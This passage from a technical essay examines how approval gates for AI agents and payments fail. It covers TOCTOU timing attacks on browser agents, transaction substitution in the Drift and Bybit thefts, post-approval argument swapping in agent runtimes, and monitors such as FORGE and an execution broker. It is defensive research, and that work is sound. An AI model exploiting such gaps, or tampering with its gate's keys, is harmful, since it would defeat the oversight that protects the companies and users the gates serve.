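This arithmetic fails against an adversary because it is valid only if the timing of a change is unrelated to the timing of the payment. A dishonest supplier who knows that the checkers approve at noon and the bank pays at three can arrange to collect the "defective" goods at two. Such goods may come back only once in many years on average, but in this case the chance of a return between the check and the payment is close to 100 per cent.

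A short gap still helps if the adversary cannot predict when it will occur. In the browser defence, about 0.13 seconds remain between the last inspection and the action, compared with around 10 seconds of planning before. Jiang and colleagues calculated an attacker's chances in a simplified model. The attacker knows that planning ends at some random moment between *a* and *b* seconds, and picks one moment to change the page. If the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, the best possible chance of success is

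$$p_{\max} = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{b-a}\right)$$

With planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the formula gives a chance of success of 0.13/5, or 2.6 per cent. Actual attempts succeeded less often, 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed moment and 3 times in 1,000 with a random one. If the gap is longer than the attacker's uncertainty, the formula gives a chance of 1, so a three-hour wait at a known time of day offers no protection of this kind.

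Even a low success rate is risky when an agent keeps trying. An attacker with a 0.3 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

### The Drift theft

An attacker who cannot change the facts may still be able to choose when an approval takes effect. On 1 April 2026, in a theft that involved no AI agent, thieves used approvals they had obtained earlier to take about 285 million dollars from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Drift blamed "a novel attack involving durable nonces", according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026).

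A signed Solana transaction normally contains the hash of a recent block, and the network rejects the transaction once that block is too old. OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) puts the limit at about 60 to 90 seconds. A durable nonce replaces the block's hash with a value stored in a separate account, so the transaction stays valid until somebody changes that value. As an example of a legitimate use, Solana describes a finance chief in Tokyo who signs a payment that a controller in New York must also approve, where 90 seconds is too short for both to sign.

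More than a year before the theft, the security company OtterSec warned that if signers cannot see what they are signing, an attacker could collect signatures on such transactions and use them at any later time.

At Drift, a five-member Security Council controlled the platform's most powerful functions, and any two members could approve a change. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the events from public blockchain records and Drift's own timeline:

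| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The thieves begin to create a worthless token and, over the following weeks, trade it among themselves to give it a price history. |
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two of them linked to council members. At least two members have by then signed transactions for the thieves. |
| 27 March | Drift replaces the council because a member is leaving or joining, which invalidates the signatures collected so far. |
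| 30 March | A new nonce account linked to a member of the new council shows that the thieves again have the approvals they need. |
| 1 April | The thieves submit two signed transactions a couple of seconds apart and become the platform's administrator. |

As administrators, the thieves made the platform accept their token as collateral for loans, switched to a price oracle they controlled, and lifted the withdrawal limits. They then removed real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. They could install the false oracle only because they had already gained control through the gate.

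Two days after the theft, before Drift had released a full account, BlockSec concluded that the thieves misled two members about what they were signing and never stole the members' keys. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a later summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the thieves had spent months posing as a trading firm. They met Drift's staff at conferences, deposited more than a million dollars of their own money, and got malicious code onto devices. Drift attributes the operation to a North Korean group.

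Unlike the approval in the file-access race, which is correct when the program gives it and becomes wrong later, the council members' approvals were wrong from the start. The delay between signing and execution let the thieves hold these approvals until everything else was ready. Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal one minute before the theft, and BlockSec suspects that the thieves were waiting for it to confirm that the system was working normally.

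### Would expiry or a waiting period have stopped it?

With ordinary expiry, the thieves would have had to submit each signed transaction within about 90 seconds instead of holding it for days. An approval given by mistake would often have expired before they could use it. BlockSec calls this short lifetime an implicit safety layer, but it might not have saved Drift. The thieves already had their token ready and had obtained approvals from two different councils within a few days. Ninety seconds would have been enough if they could mislead two members at about the same time.

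A mandatory delay between approval and execution (a timelock) would have helped more. The transfer of control would have been publicly visible throughout the delay, and the council could have cancelled it. According to Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*, Drift had a timelock until 27 March, when the new council started work with no delay. BlockSec and the law firm Crowell & Moring identify instant execution as a major weakness, and Crowell & Moring recommends a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours for major financial and administrative actions.

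A delay would have worked only if somebody had been watching and had the power to cancel. OtterSec had published a search that lists any durable nonce accounts linked to a given signer. Running it routinely on Drift's public records could have turned up the accounts created on 23 March, nine days before the theft. Thieves could also get around a delay if the council can set the waiting period to zero with immediate effect, because they could mislead its members into doing that first.

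Replacing the council on 27 March accidentally revoked every earlier approval at once, which gave Drift about three more days. Revoking them deliberately would have been harder, because a member who has signed a durable nonce transaction cannot withdraw the signature. The member must realise that something is wrong, and then somebody with authority over the nonce account has to change the stored value.

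Solana's developers may remove durable nonces. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) reports on a draft of 5 November that would require every transaction to refer to a recent block. The draft's stated purpose is to simplify the network's validation rules, which it links to past bugs and security flaws. Companies that sign transactions offline or across time zones would have to find another method.

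### Comparing the remedies

The same remedies are available for the invoice, and each leaves a different risk:

| Remedy | How it would work for the invoice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The approval lapses five minutes after the delivery report. | The goods leave within the five minutes. |
| Re-checking at the moment of use | The payment service asks the warehouse again just before it instructs the bank. | The goods leave in the last moment, or nobody has recorded the return yet. |
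| Revocation | The warehouse withdraws its report when the goods leave. | The withdrawal reaches the payment service too late. |
| Locking | The warehouse accepts no returns until the payment is complete. | Somebody ignores the lock. |
| Atomic check and action | One system holds the delivery record and the money, and checks and pays in a single step. | The record is wrong. |
| Mandatory delay | The payment waits for 24 hours, during which the finance department can cancel it. | Nobody reviews it, or the goods leave while it waits. |

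Expiry is the simplest safeguard to add, because the actuator needs only a clock and the signed expiry time. The attestations in Salfeld-Nebgen's action hub expire this way. The period is hard to choose, because a short one forces agents and people to repeat approvals that were still good, while a long one leaves more time for something to change. Limiting a grant to a single use doesn't solve this, since it prevents a second payment but doesn't determine when the first one happens.

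Revocation allows approvals to last longer, but it is less safe than expiry when a message gets lost. An approval stays valid if the message revoking it never arrives, whereas an expiring approval becomes invalid without any message. A system can combine the two by issuing short approvals and renewing them while the conditions hold. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a research system that gives an agent time-limited permissions for each part of a task and withdraws them as soon as that part is finished. Rashidi regards authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever" as one of four root causes of the weaknesses that this research addresses. Only two of the 39 papers in the survey, by Lilienthal and Hong and by Jiang and colleagues, deal specifically with TOCTOU.

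Sometimes software acts before the check has finished. Rashidi cites a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that has since been corrected. When a user opened a folder from an unknown source, older versions could run code from it before the user had said whether to trust it. The program needed to wait for the user's answer, and re-checking would not have helped.

Locking removes the gap if everyone who can change the fact respects the lock. A company can arrange this with its own warehouse, but it cannot lock the price on somebody else's website. A seller may agree to hold a quoted price for 15 minutes, which has the same effect for the buyer. Locks can also tie up goods unnecessarily. If the agent crashes after locking them, they stay unavailable until somebody releases the lock or it expires. If the lock expires while the payment is still under way, the gap reopens.

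Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer both locking and atomic actions. With locking, the browser would briefly stop the page from changing the area around a button while the agent clicks it. With an atomic action, the agent would submit the click with a precondition, such as a hash of the relevant part of the page, and the browser would perform the click only if the precondition still held. Neither exists yet as a general feature.

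### Why does atomicity stop at the edge of the blockchain?

A blockchain makes a smart contract's check and action atomic. The computers on the network process transactions in an agreed order, with the same effect as if each ran alone. Suppose a contract holds the company's digital money and pays the supplier if the delivery record on the chain is marked "delivered" and the budget is sufficient. No other transaction can change the record or spend the budget between the check and the payment. If one step fails, the network undoes the others. On Solana, however, the step that uses up a durable nonce remains in effect even when the rest of the transaction fails, according to Solana's *Durable Nonces*.

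The guarantee covers only data on the chain. The contract checks the delivery record and pays in one atomic step, but if the goods left an hour ago and no oracle has reported it, the contract acts on an outdated record. In Ciliberto and colleagues' terms, atomicity keeps the clauses true of the record but does not provide fidelity.

If the supplier wants euros in an ordinary bank account, the contract also loses atomicity on the actuator's side, because an outside program has to instruct the bank. In the seconds or hours before it does, the company may return the goods or withdraw the approval. The blockchain also cannot undo a bank transfer. If the contract marks the invoice as paid before the bank acts, the entry will be false if the transfer fails. If it waits for the bank's confirmation, the chain may still show the invoice as unpaid after the money has left the account.

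Developers can narrow this gap by moving the last check to the actuator. The payment instruction could include the version number of the delivery record that the checkers read, and the payment service would reject the instruction if the number had changed. The precondition for a browser click works the same way. The check and the transfer become fully atomic only if a single system controls both the record and the transfer, and a warehouse and a bank rarely share one.

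Atomicity also does not protect against a bad approval. At Drift, the network checked two valid signatures and transferred control in a single uninterrupted step, as the council's rules allowed.

### Waiting for people without relying on old facts

Unlike the other remedies, a delay is meant to widen the gap. This helps when an approval was wrong from the start, because people need time to notice a strange transaction, ask the signer about it and cancel it. In the KelpDAO theft, it took 46 minutes to pause the contracts. Drift's thieves emptied the platform in about 12 minutes, so a 46-minute response there would have come too late.

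But the facts behind a good approval can change during the wait. For the delivery record in the earlier calculation, a 24-hour delay raises the chance of a change from 0.012 to 3.3 per cent, and a 72-hour delay raises it to 9.5 per cent. Short expiry times also conflict with these delays, since an attestation that lasts five minutes always expires before a 24-hour wait ends.

The solution is to treat the decision and the facts separately. The checkers approve the payment on Monday at noon, and everyone with the power to cancel it receives a notice. If nobody has objected by Tuesday at noon, the payment service obtains a new delivery report and pays only if it can do so within five minutes. This gives people a day to spot a bad approval, while the facts used for the payment are only a few minutes old, plus however long the warehouse takes to record a return.

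Few companies would want to wait a day for every payment, and an agent that handles hundreds of invoices would produce more notices than anyone could read. Delays therefore suit rare actions with large consequences, such as replacing the people who hold the keys, changing a supplier's bank account or raising a spending limit. The facts behind such decisions usually change slowly, so waiting a day adds little risk. A strict spending limit protects the company better when a purchase depends on the current price of a share or an airline ticket, because a day's delay would make the original check almost worthless.

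## Is the action that runs the one that was approved?

Even when every fact behind an approval is true and recent, the wrong payment can go out if the checkers approve one action and the payment service runs another. The invoice payment takes at least five forms before the bank acts on it:

1. An employee asks the agent to pay the supplier.
2. The agent plans the steps.
3. The agent turns the plan into a structured call with an account number and an amount.
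4. A screen shows the approvers what the call would do.
5. The payment service sends the bank a string of bytes.

Each form is translated from an earlier one, and any translation can change the payment. Wu and colleagues note that the final action can differ materially from the request or plan behind it, and that an approval may cover only an earlier version. The binding problem is to make an approval apply to the action that runs and to nothing else.

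*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions that an approval must meet to offer any protection. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. Typing "yes" in the agent's own chat window fails the first condition. A one-time code fails the second because it works for any call.

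### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at 1.46 billion dollars, and other accounts put it between 1.4 and 1.5 billion. Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet that required at least three signatures per transaction. Its signers used a web page run by Safe, the wallet's developer.

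Bybit later said that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's credentials. According to the forensic report quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), somebody had replaced part of the page's code on 19 February with a version that targeted Bybit's next transaction. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft.

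*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the transaction was swapped. The signers opened what looked like a routine transfer from Bybit's offline storage to its everyday wallet. When a signer approved it, the web page sent a different transaction to the signing device. The page then restored the original details, so the other signers probably saw the routine transfer too. Once the thieves had the signatures they needed, they submitted the substitute to Ethereum themselves.

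The substitute changed the address where the wallet looks up its program. This moved no money, but it made the wallet run a program written by the thieves, which let them empty it.

The gate worked throughout. The wallet's contract checked the signatures against the transaction it was about to run and found them valid, but the signers had never meant to approve that transaction. DL News reports that the investigators found no compromise of Bybit's own systems and, according to Safe, no flaw in Safe's contracts.

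Andrew Fierman of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers had approved the transaction without verifying the full details on their signing devices. Those details would have been difficult to verify. Rivas and colleagues show the two requests side by side as a wallet might have displayed them, and the requests differ in a few lines of unreadable data. The most important difference was a single digit that made the wallet run another contract's code with access to the wallet's own storage. Even a signer who noticed the digit might have accepted it, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type in January.

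According to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the 2024 thefts of $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from the lending platform Radiant also involved people seeing one transaction and signing another.

Bybit's loss was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, a larger exchange. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports on the company's investigation. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that nobody stole Binance's keys, and that its own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. Exchanges let software authorise everyday withdrawals without human approval, and that software needs protection against substituted transactions, as a human signer does.

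### The screen is an oracle

Bybit's signers could not read the transaction, so they relied on a web page that showed what it would do. The display is an oracle for a human approver because it reports a fact that the approver has no other practical way to check. Requiring three signers gave little protection because all of them depended on the same page.

Most people check the parts of a request that a false display can most easily show correctly. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When signing, 78 per cent check the amount and 71 per cent check the recipient's address, but few examine the more technical fields. While 64 per cent said they trust familiar interfaces or brands, only 32 per cent said they rely on the contract data. In a second study, 30 people viewed simulated signing requests and signed a suspicious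 contract as often as an ordinary spending request, in 43 per cent of cases.

### One form and one hash

Binding starts with a canonical form, a single standard way of writing each action. "EUR 40,000" and "40000.00 euros" are the same amount but different strings, so their hashes differ. *CAVA* (2026), a protocol for verifying agents' actions, points out that a rule tied to raw text may miss the same action when it is worded differently. *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, therefore applies its rules to the canonical form, not the agent's raw output.

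Wu and colleagues state the requirement as follows, where *x*₁ ≡ *x*₂ means that two actions are the same in every respect that matters to the decision:

$$x_1 \equiv x_2 \iff \mathrm{Canon}(x_1)=\mathrm{Canon}(x_2)$$

Somebody has to list which details of an action its canonical form must include. If the list includes the amount but omits the currency, payments of 40,000 euros and 40,000 pounds have the same canonical form, and an approval for one also covers the other. Kodathala and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested the approval forms in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both ran after the user accepted.

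The gate then computes a hash of the complete canonical action, id(*x*) = *H*(Canon(*x*)), and each approver signs that hash. The payment service recomputes the hash from the payment it is about to make, and refuses to pay if the result differs. European payment rules have a narrower requirement that the code a customer uses to approve a remote payment be specific to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid.

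Much agent software doesn't ensure that the action that runs is the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and can pause it for approval. In four of the eight where they could measure whether an approval was bound to a specific action, other software could change the action after approval. Two of these, LangGraph and Agno, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes. In scripted tests, attackers who swapped the arguments after approval always succeeded if the approval covered only the session, and never if it covered the hash of the action.

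### Reading the action on another device

Bybit's signatures already covered every parameter of the transaction, so a better hash would not have protected it. The signers needed a description of the transaction that the corrupted page did not control. A separate signing device can provide one by decoding the data with its own software and showing the result on its own screen. Rivas and colleagues write that this can help even when an attacker fully controls the signer's computer.

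The device must also be able to decode the transaction. The signing standard Bybit's wallet used makes the outer fields readable, but not an instruction nested inside one of them, and the harmful instruction was nested. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet contract that allows only the few kinds of transfer an exchange needs. Its requests would be easier to display, and it would have no general function for running other contracts' code. They also suggest a service that automatically checks signed transactions against fixed rules.

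Clearer descriptions help people recognize risky signing requests. Qin and Duan built a prototype that translates requests into plain language and adds warnings. In a test with 128 participants, those who used it identified risky requests more accurately than those who used an ordinary wallet.

Cards that trusted software generates from the actual call help AI approvers even more. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 current language models a series of requests to approve or refuse, together with the user's original task. In one, the user had asked the agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent had added a blind copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused when they saw the card. Across 23 attacks, the share that the models caught rose from 30 per cent with the description to 98 per cent with the card.

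With the card, the models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and without those refusals the figure would have been 2 per cent. The experiment included no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often people would notice the same attacks.

In these tests, a trusted card on a phone worked no measurably better than one on the agent's own computer. But the simulated attackers never controlled the computer's display, so the result is weak evidence about a case like Bybit's. In Kodathala and colleagues' own design, the phone shows a web page from the gate, and the component that signs cannot display what it is signing. An attacker who controlled that page could show one action and obtain a signature for another. When the researchers removed the assumption of an honest page from their formal model, the proof tool found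 this attack. The agent cannot reach the display in this design, but the approver still depends on it as an oracle.

### A grant for one action, once

An approval also has to stop working after use. In five of the audited cases, an approval worked only once in normal operation but worked again if somebody restored an earlier saved state of the agent. The record of its use was stored in the agent's state, so restoring the earlier version erased it.

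An approval with a random identifier can still be used twice if two payment servers keep separate records and each accepts the identifier. To prevent this, every attempt has to go through one shared record, which only the first attempt can change from "unused" to "used".

Wu and colleagues combine these measures in EBL-Core, the specification whose decision function introduced the limits of a gate. Their worked example is a transfer of USDC, a digital token worth one dollar:

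| Stage | In the example |
|---|---|
| Intent | A trusted record of the request: at most 10,000 USDC from a named account to an approved recipient, within a set period |
| Candidate | The exact payment: 7,500 USDC to Alice on a named network, with a fee of at most 25 |
| Evidence | Records that Alice is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money, and that the required approvers have agreed to this payment |
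| Decision | The gate allows the payment, because it fits the intent and both policies and all the required evidence is valid |
| Release contract | A record that ties the decision to the hashes of everything above, the policy versions and a validity period |
| Grant | A single-use authorisation for this candidate alone |
| Redemption | The actuator's side checks the conditions again, uses up the grant and makes the payment |

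The release contract records what the gate decided and on what conditions, so that another program can check the decision before anyone issues a grant. It is not a smart contract and does not authorise anything by itself. Because the grant is separate, a stolen copy of the record is not enough to make a payment.

At redemption, the main conditions are

$$\mathrm{id}(x_r)=\mathrm{id}(x)\;\land\;\mathrm{state}(g)=\text{ISSUED}\;\land\;t_r\in[t_{\text{start}},t_{\text{end}}]\;\land\;\mathrm{Current}$$

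Here *x* is the approved candidate, *x_r* is the payment somebody now wants to make, *g* is the grant, and *t_r* is the time of redemption. Current means that the policies, evidence and context are the ones used for the decision, and that the evidence is still valid. If somebody changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, the two hashes differ and redemption fails, so paying Bob requires a new decision. A grant starts as ISSUED and ends as CONSUMED, EXPIRED or REVOKED, after which no operation can make it usable again.

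The small implementation that let only one of 32 simultaneous redemptions succeed also gave the expected result on all 34 static test cases, which included malformed inputs, policy violations and missing evidence. It did the same on all 15 checks of altered records and the grant's life cycle. Wu and colleagues also ran 100 races between a redemption and a revocation, and no payment went through after a revocation.

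During development, the tests showed that the decision program and the verifier classified an empty recipient field differently, which the team then corrected. But the two programs share the code that produces the canonical form and the hash. If that code left out a field, both would make the same mistake and the verifier would not detect it.

Besides the limits on evidence, execution and outcomes, Wu and colleagues state that EBL-Core does not establish that the basic policy is right, the keys are safe, or the record of intent captures what a person meant.

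In the Bybit theft, three valid signatures on the substitute transaction would have counted as valid evidence of approval. EBL-Core would have refused the transaction if its record of intent described a routine transfer and did not come from the same corrupted page. A basic policy forbidding changes to the wallet's program would have stopped the theft whatever the signers saw.

### The trusted adapter

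An approved action usually needs one more translation before a bank or another service can carry it out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) assigns this translation to a component called a trusted adapter. In this design, the agent proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, such as "send this email to this address". A conventional program allows or denies the action, and if it is allowed, the adapter turns it into a real call. The agent never writes the call itself, so it can't hide anything in the technical details.

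Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem that, in this arrangement, nothing the language model writes can make a denied action run if the program that decides is correct and every action passes through it. The theorem's stated conditions do not cover the adapter, but its conclusion depends on it, because a faulty adapter can turn a permitted action into a different one. Elsewhere in the paper, they count adapters among the security-critical components and recommend running them in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox would be of limited use here, since a payment adapter must be able to reach the bank.

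Suppose that all four checkers correctly approve the payment of 40,000 euros, the hash matches, and the grant is unused. The adapter can still defeat the approval in several ways:

- It converts the amount to 4,000,000 cents, but the bank's system expects whole euros, so the instruction is for 4 million euros.
- The approved action names the supplier but not the account. The adapter looks up the account in an address book that somebody has altered.
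- The bank is slow to answer, so the adapter sends the instruction again, and the bank pays twice on a single-use grant.

The company could avoid translating after approval by having the checkers sign the hash of the exact bytes that will go to the bank. But few people can read those bytes, so another program would have to translate and display them for the checkers. The company would then have to trust that program instead of the adapter, and the program would be in the same position as Safe's web page.

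A comparison between two translators reduces the dependence on each. The adapter *A* produces the bank instruction, and a decoder *D*, which other programmers have written from the bank's documentation, translates it back. The payment service sends the instruction only if the result matches the approved action:

$$\mathrm{Canon}(D(A(x)))=\mathrm{Canon}(x)$$

This catches the error in the units, because the decoder reads 4 million euros where the checkers approved 40,000. It catches the altered address book only if the approved action includes the account number. It does not catch the double payment, because each instruction is correct on its own. To prevent it, each instruction needs a unique number that the bank will not accept twice. If both teams misread the documentation in the same way, as programmers did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the comparison succeeds even though the payment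 is wrong.

### Is it what the person wanted?

A company can bind an approval perfectly to a payment and still pay the wrong supplier. Suppose two suppliers named Müller have each delivered goods and sent an invoice for 40,000 euros. An employee asks the agent to pay Müller, meaning the one whose invoice is due today, and the agent chooses the other. The delivery report is true, the approval screen shows the payment accurately, and the bank receives exactly the instruction that the checkers approved.

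Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their gate can detect that someone replaced the recipient after the request was recorded, but not that the record named the wrong recipient from the start. Bhattarai and Vu likewise separate authorisation, which prevents forbidden actions, from overall safety, which also covers harm from permitted ones. The mistake here concerns a single request, and the rules for paying suppliers may be good. It therefore differs from a gap in the written rules, which is a failure of adequacy.

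Such mistakes are easier to find when the checkers have a record of the request that does not come from the agent. The employee could select the invoice from a list, or the checkers could compare the payment with the original purchase order. The language models that refused the blind copy could do so because they had the user's task, which named only one recipient. Even with the task and an accurate card, they missed 12 per cent of attacks that openly substituted one value for another. Some models accepted the substitute when it looked plausible, as a second supplier called Müller would.

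## What makes the gate the only way to act?

A gate can block only the actions that pass through it. The checkers for the 40,000-euro invoice may read true reports, decide correctly and bind their approval to the exact payment, but an employee who can also log in to the bank can pay without their approval. Suppose the gate wrongly approves 0.05 per cent of the bad payments it checks, the figure for four independent checkers, and 2 per cent of attempted bad payments take another route. The company then makes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0005, or about 2.05 per cent, of all attempted bad payments. Perfect checkers would reduce that only to 2 per cent, while closing the other route would reduce it to 0.05 per cent.

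### The reference monitor

James Anderson described the reference monitor in 1972, in a study of computer security for the US Air Force. It is the component that decides whether a program may use a protected resource, such as a file. Anderson set three requirements:

- Every request for the resource goes through the monitor.
- The programs it controls cannot alter it or switch it off.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

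An invoice gate can fail any of the three requirements. An employee's bank login breaks the first. If the agent can edit the list of registered keys, it can add its own keys and sign as three checkers, which breaks the second. If the gate has a million lines of code, nobody can establish that it meets the first two requirements, so it fails the third. A language model as the gate also fails the third, because nobody can predict how it will respond to every input.

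The usual name for the first requirement is complete mediation, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it in 1975. They wrote that a system must check every access to every object, so it needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They also warned against reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. The isolation assumption in Ciliberto and colleagues' theorem, that the agent can act only through the Airlock, is complete mediation applied to an AI agent.

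### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Even a monitor that sees every request cannot enforce every rule. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens. Let *P* be the set of acceptable histories and σ the history of one run. *P* is a safety property if

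$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\,\text{finite } \tau \leq \sigma:\;\; \forall \sigma' \geq \tau,\; \sigma' \notin P$$

Here τ ≤ σ means that σ begins with τ. So every unacceptable history has a finite beginning, a "bad prefix", that no later event can correct. The monitor enforces the rule by refusing the event that would complete the bad prefix.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies this to agents that look for security weaknesses. In its example, a client lets an agent send up to 10,000 read-only requests to the client's own web addresses. Request 10,001 would complete a bad prefix, and so would a request to another company's address, even if a page on the client's site had redirected the agent there. The monitor refuses both without having to determine whether the agent made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.

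"The supplier eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because no finite history can violate it. However long the supplier has waited, the money could still arrive later. "The supplier gets paid within 30 days" is a safety property, because if the supplier is still unpaid when day 31 begins, the violation is permanent. But a gate can't enforce that rule either, because it can't stop the deadline from passing.

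In 2013, David Basin and colleagues divided events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. For a rule to be enforceable, every violation must begin with a sequence of events that already breaks the rule and ends in an event the monitor could have prevented. "No payment after the approval expires" meets this condition if the payment service waits for the gate. "No payment from this account without approval" does not meet it if employees can pay through their own bank logins, because the gate can't prevent those payments, though it may detect them on the next bank statement.

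This result makes part of the actuator gap precise. Whether a gate can enforce a rule depends on which events other components allow it to stop. Improving the gate's own logic cannot turn an event it can only observe into one it can prevent, but the bank can do this by refusing every instruction that lacks the gate's approval.

### Why a signature does not close the other routes

A signed approval has no effect on a bank that never asks for it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) makes the same point about software that manages cloud computers. If an agent or the program around it keeps a working credential, the gate's certificate is only a record for later audits and can't prevent the agent from acting.

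For the invoice, the company has to make the payment service the only party whose instructions the bank accepts. It must remove payment rights from employees' logins, cancel cards and standing authorisations on the account, and find any other program that holds a bank credential. It must then keep checking, because somebody may later open another route to the account for a good reason. None of this work is cryptographic, and some of it depends on what the bank offers its customers.

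Digital money in a smart contract is an exception. The contract is both the gate and the actuator, so every transfer has to go through it. The Drift and Bybit thieves obtained approvals that gave them control of the platform and the wallet, so they didn't need a way around the gate.

If every other route is closed, the company can pay nobody when the gate or the payment service breaks down. He and Yu therefore allow an emergency route for people, with separate credentials that no agent can obtain, but their security theorem does not cover it. KelpDAO's emergency keys, which stopped the theft of another 40,000 tokens, show why a company would want such a route. But the route is also a way around the gate, so it needs its own approvals and records.

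### A gate at the tool call

Developers have tried putting the gate in three places: where the agent calls a tool, where the credential is issued, and at the outer edge of the system the agent runs in. The gate's position determines what it can interpret and what it can miss.

In February 2026, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, introduced FORGE, a monitor that intercepts an agent's tool calls. Its policies are in Datalog, a logical language in which evaluation always finishes with a definite answer. One rule reads:

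```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

A FORGE rule blocks an action if the action sends something outside the organisation, untrusted material has influenced it, and it carries secret data. FORGE works out the last two conditions from a graph of the agent's history, which links each message and tool result to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. If an email depends on a summary, and the summary depends on an outside document, the email counts as influenced by untrusted material. A similar rule for the invoice could block a payment if the account number came from an email instead of the supplier register.

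The guarantee holds only if every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect and the facts in the graph accurately describe what happened. The second condition makes the software that records the agent's history an oracle. If it records an irrelevant link, FORGE may block a harmless action, and if it misses a link, the policy cannot account for that influence.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and banking tasks that Lilienthal and Hong also used, with GPT-4o as the agent. All the runs in this comparison also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence against planted instructions. With that defence alone, 14.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, and adding FORGE reduced the figure to 0.9 per cent. Most of the remainder were attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successes.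 Without them, the rate was 0.2 per cent.

The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with FORGE, 62.5 per cent compared with 83.7 per cent without it. Under a stricter policy, which blocked consequential calls whenever the agent had read anything untrusted, it completed only 33.2 per cent.

The loss depends heavily on how well the policy fits the work. On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, where the policy encoded the airline's own rules, the average success rate across three models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. When FORGE blocked a call, it returned the reason, so the agent could correct the mistake. In a system where several agents research drug side effects, FORGE prevented all unauthorised access to a government database, which had occurred 40 times in 15 runs without it. Every answer remained correct.

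A decision typically took less than a millisecond. Whole tasks slowed down more, partly because agents retried after a refusal. On AgentDojo, the average run lengthened from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds.

The weakness of this position is that FORGE covers only the calls that developers have connected to it, through the tool functions of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests. Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantee about actions that leave the agent's software in any other way.

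### A gate at the credential

He and Yu's Sovereign Execution Broker, from June 2026, sits in front of the target system and does not monitor the agent. The agent has no credential that could change anything. To act, it submits a proposal to a separate gate. If the gate approves, it signs a certificate, which the agent presents to the broker. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate has not been revoked or used before, and that the target has not changed since the approval. It then obtains a short-lived credential for this one action and carries the action out.

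The broker also checks whether the target system can enforce the limits in the certificate. A cloud provider may be able to restrict a credential to one firewall but not to one setting of that firewall. In that case, the request has to go through another program that inspects its contents, and if no such program exists, the broker rejects the request. Similarly, if a bank can limit a credential to "payments" but not to one supplier and one amount, something else has to check those details on every instruction.

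He and Yu injected nine kinds of fault, with 1,000 cases each, including altered requests, reused certificates and an unreachable revocation service. No invalid action got through. The broker also handled 50 simulated crashes without carrying out any action twice. When all outstanding certificates were revoked, the broker began rejecting them within 5.2 seconds.

All nine kinds of fault concern requests that reach the broker, so the tests do not measure whether anything can bypass it. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because its proof assumes that the target system rejects everyone but the broker, including an agent that tries to act directly. Whether that assumption holds depends on how carefully an administrator has configured every account.

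The broker added 28 milliseconds to a typical change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. It added 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud according to the paper's measurements, or about 195 according to its conclusion. Most of the added time was spent looking up the target's current state and obtaining the credential. Such a delay is trivial for a supplier payment.

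He and Yu did not measure whether agents still complete their tasks, and strict checks for changes could be a nuisance. With no tolerance for change, the broker rejected 4.2 per cent of requests in a simulated busy system. Even an edited description counted as a change.

### A gate at the edge of the system

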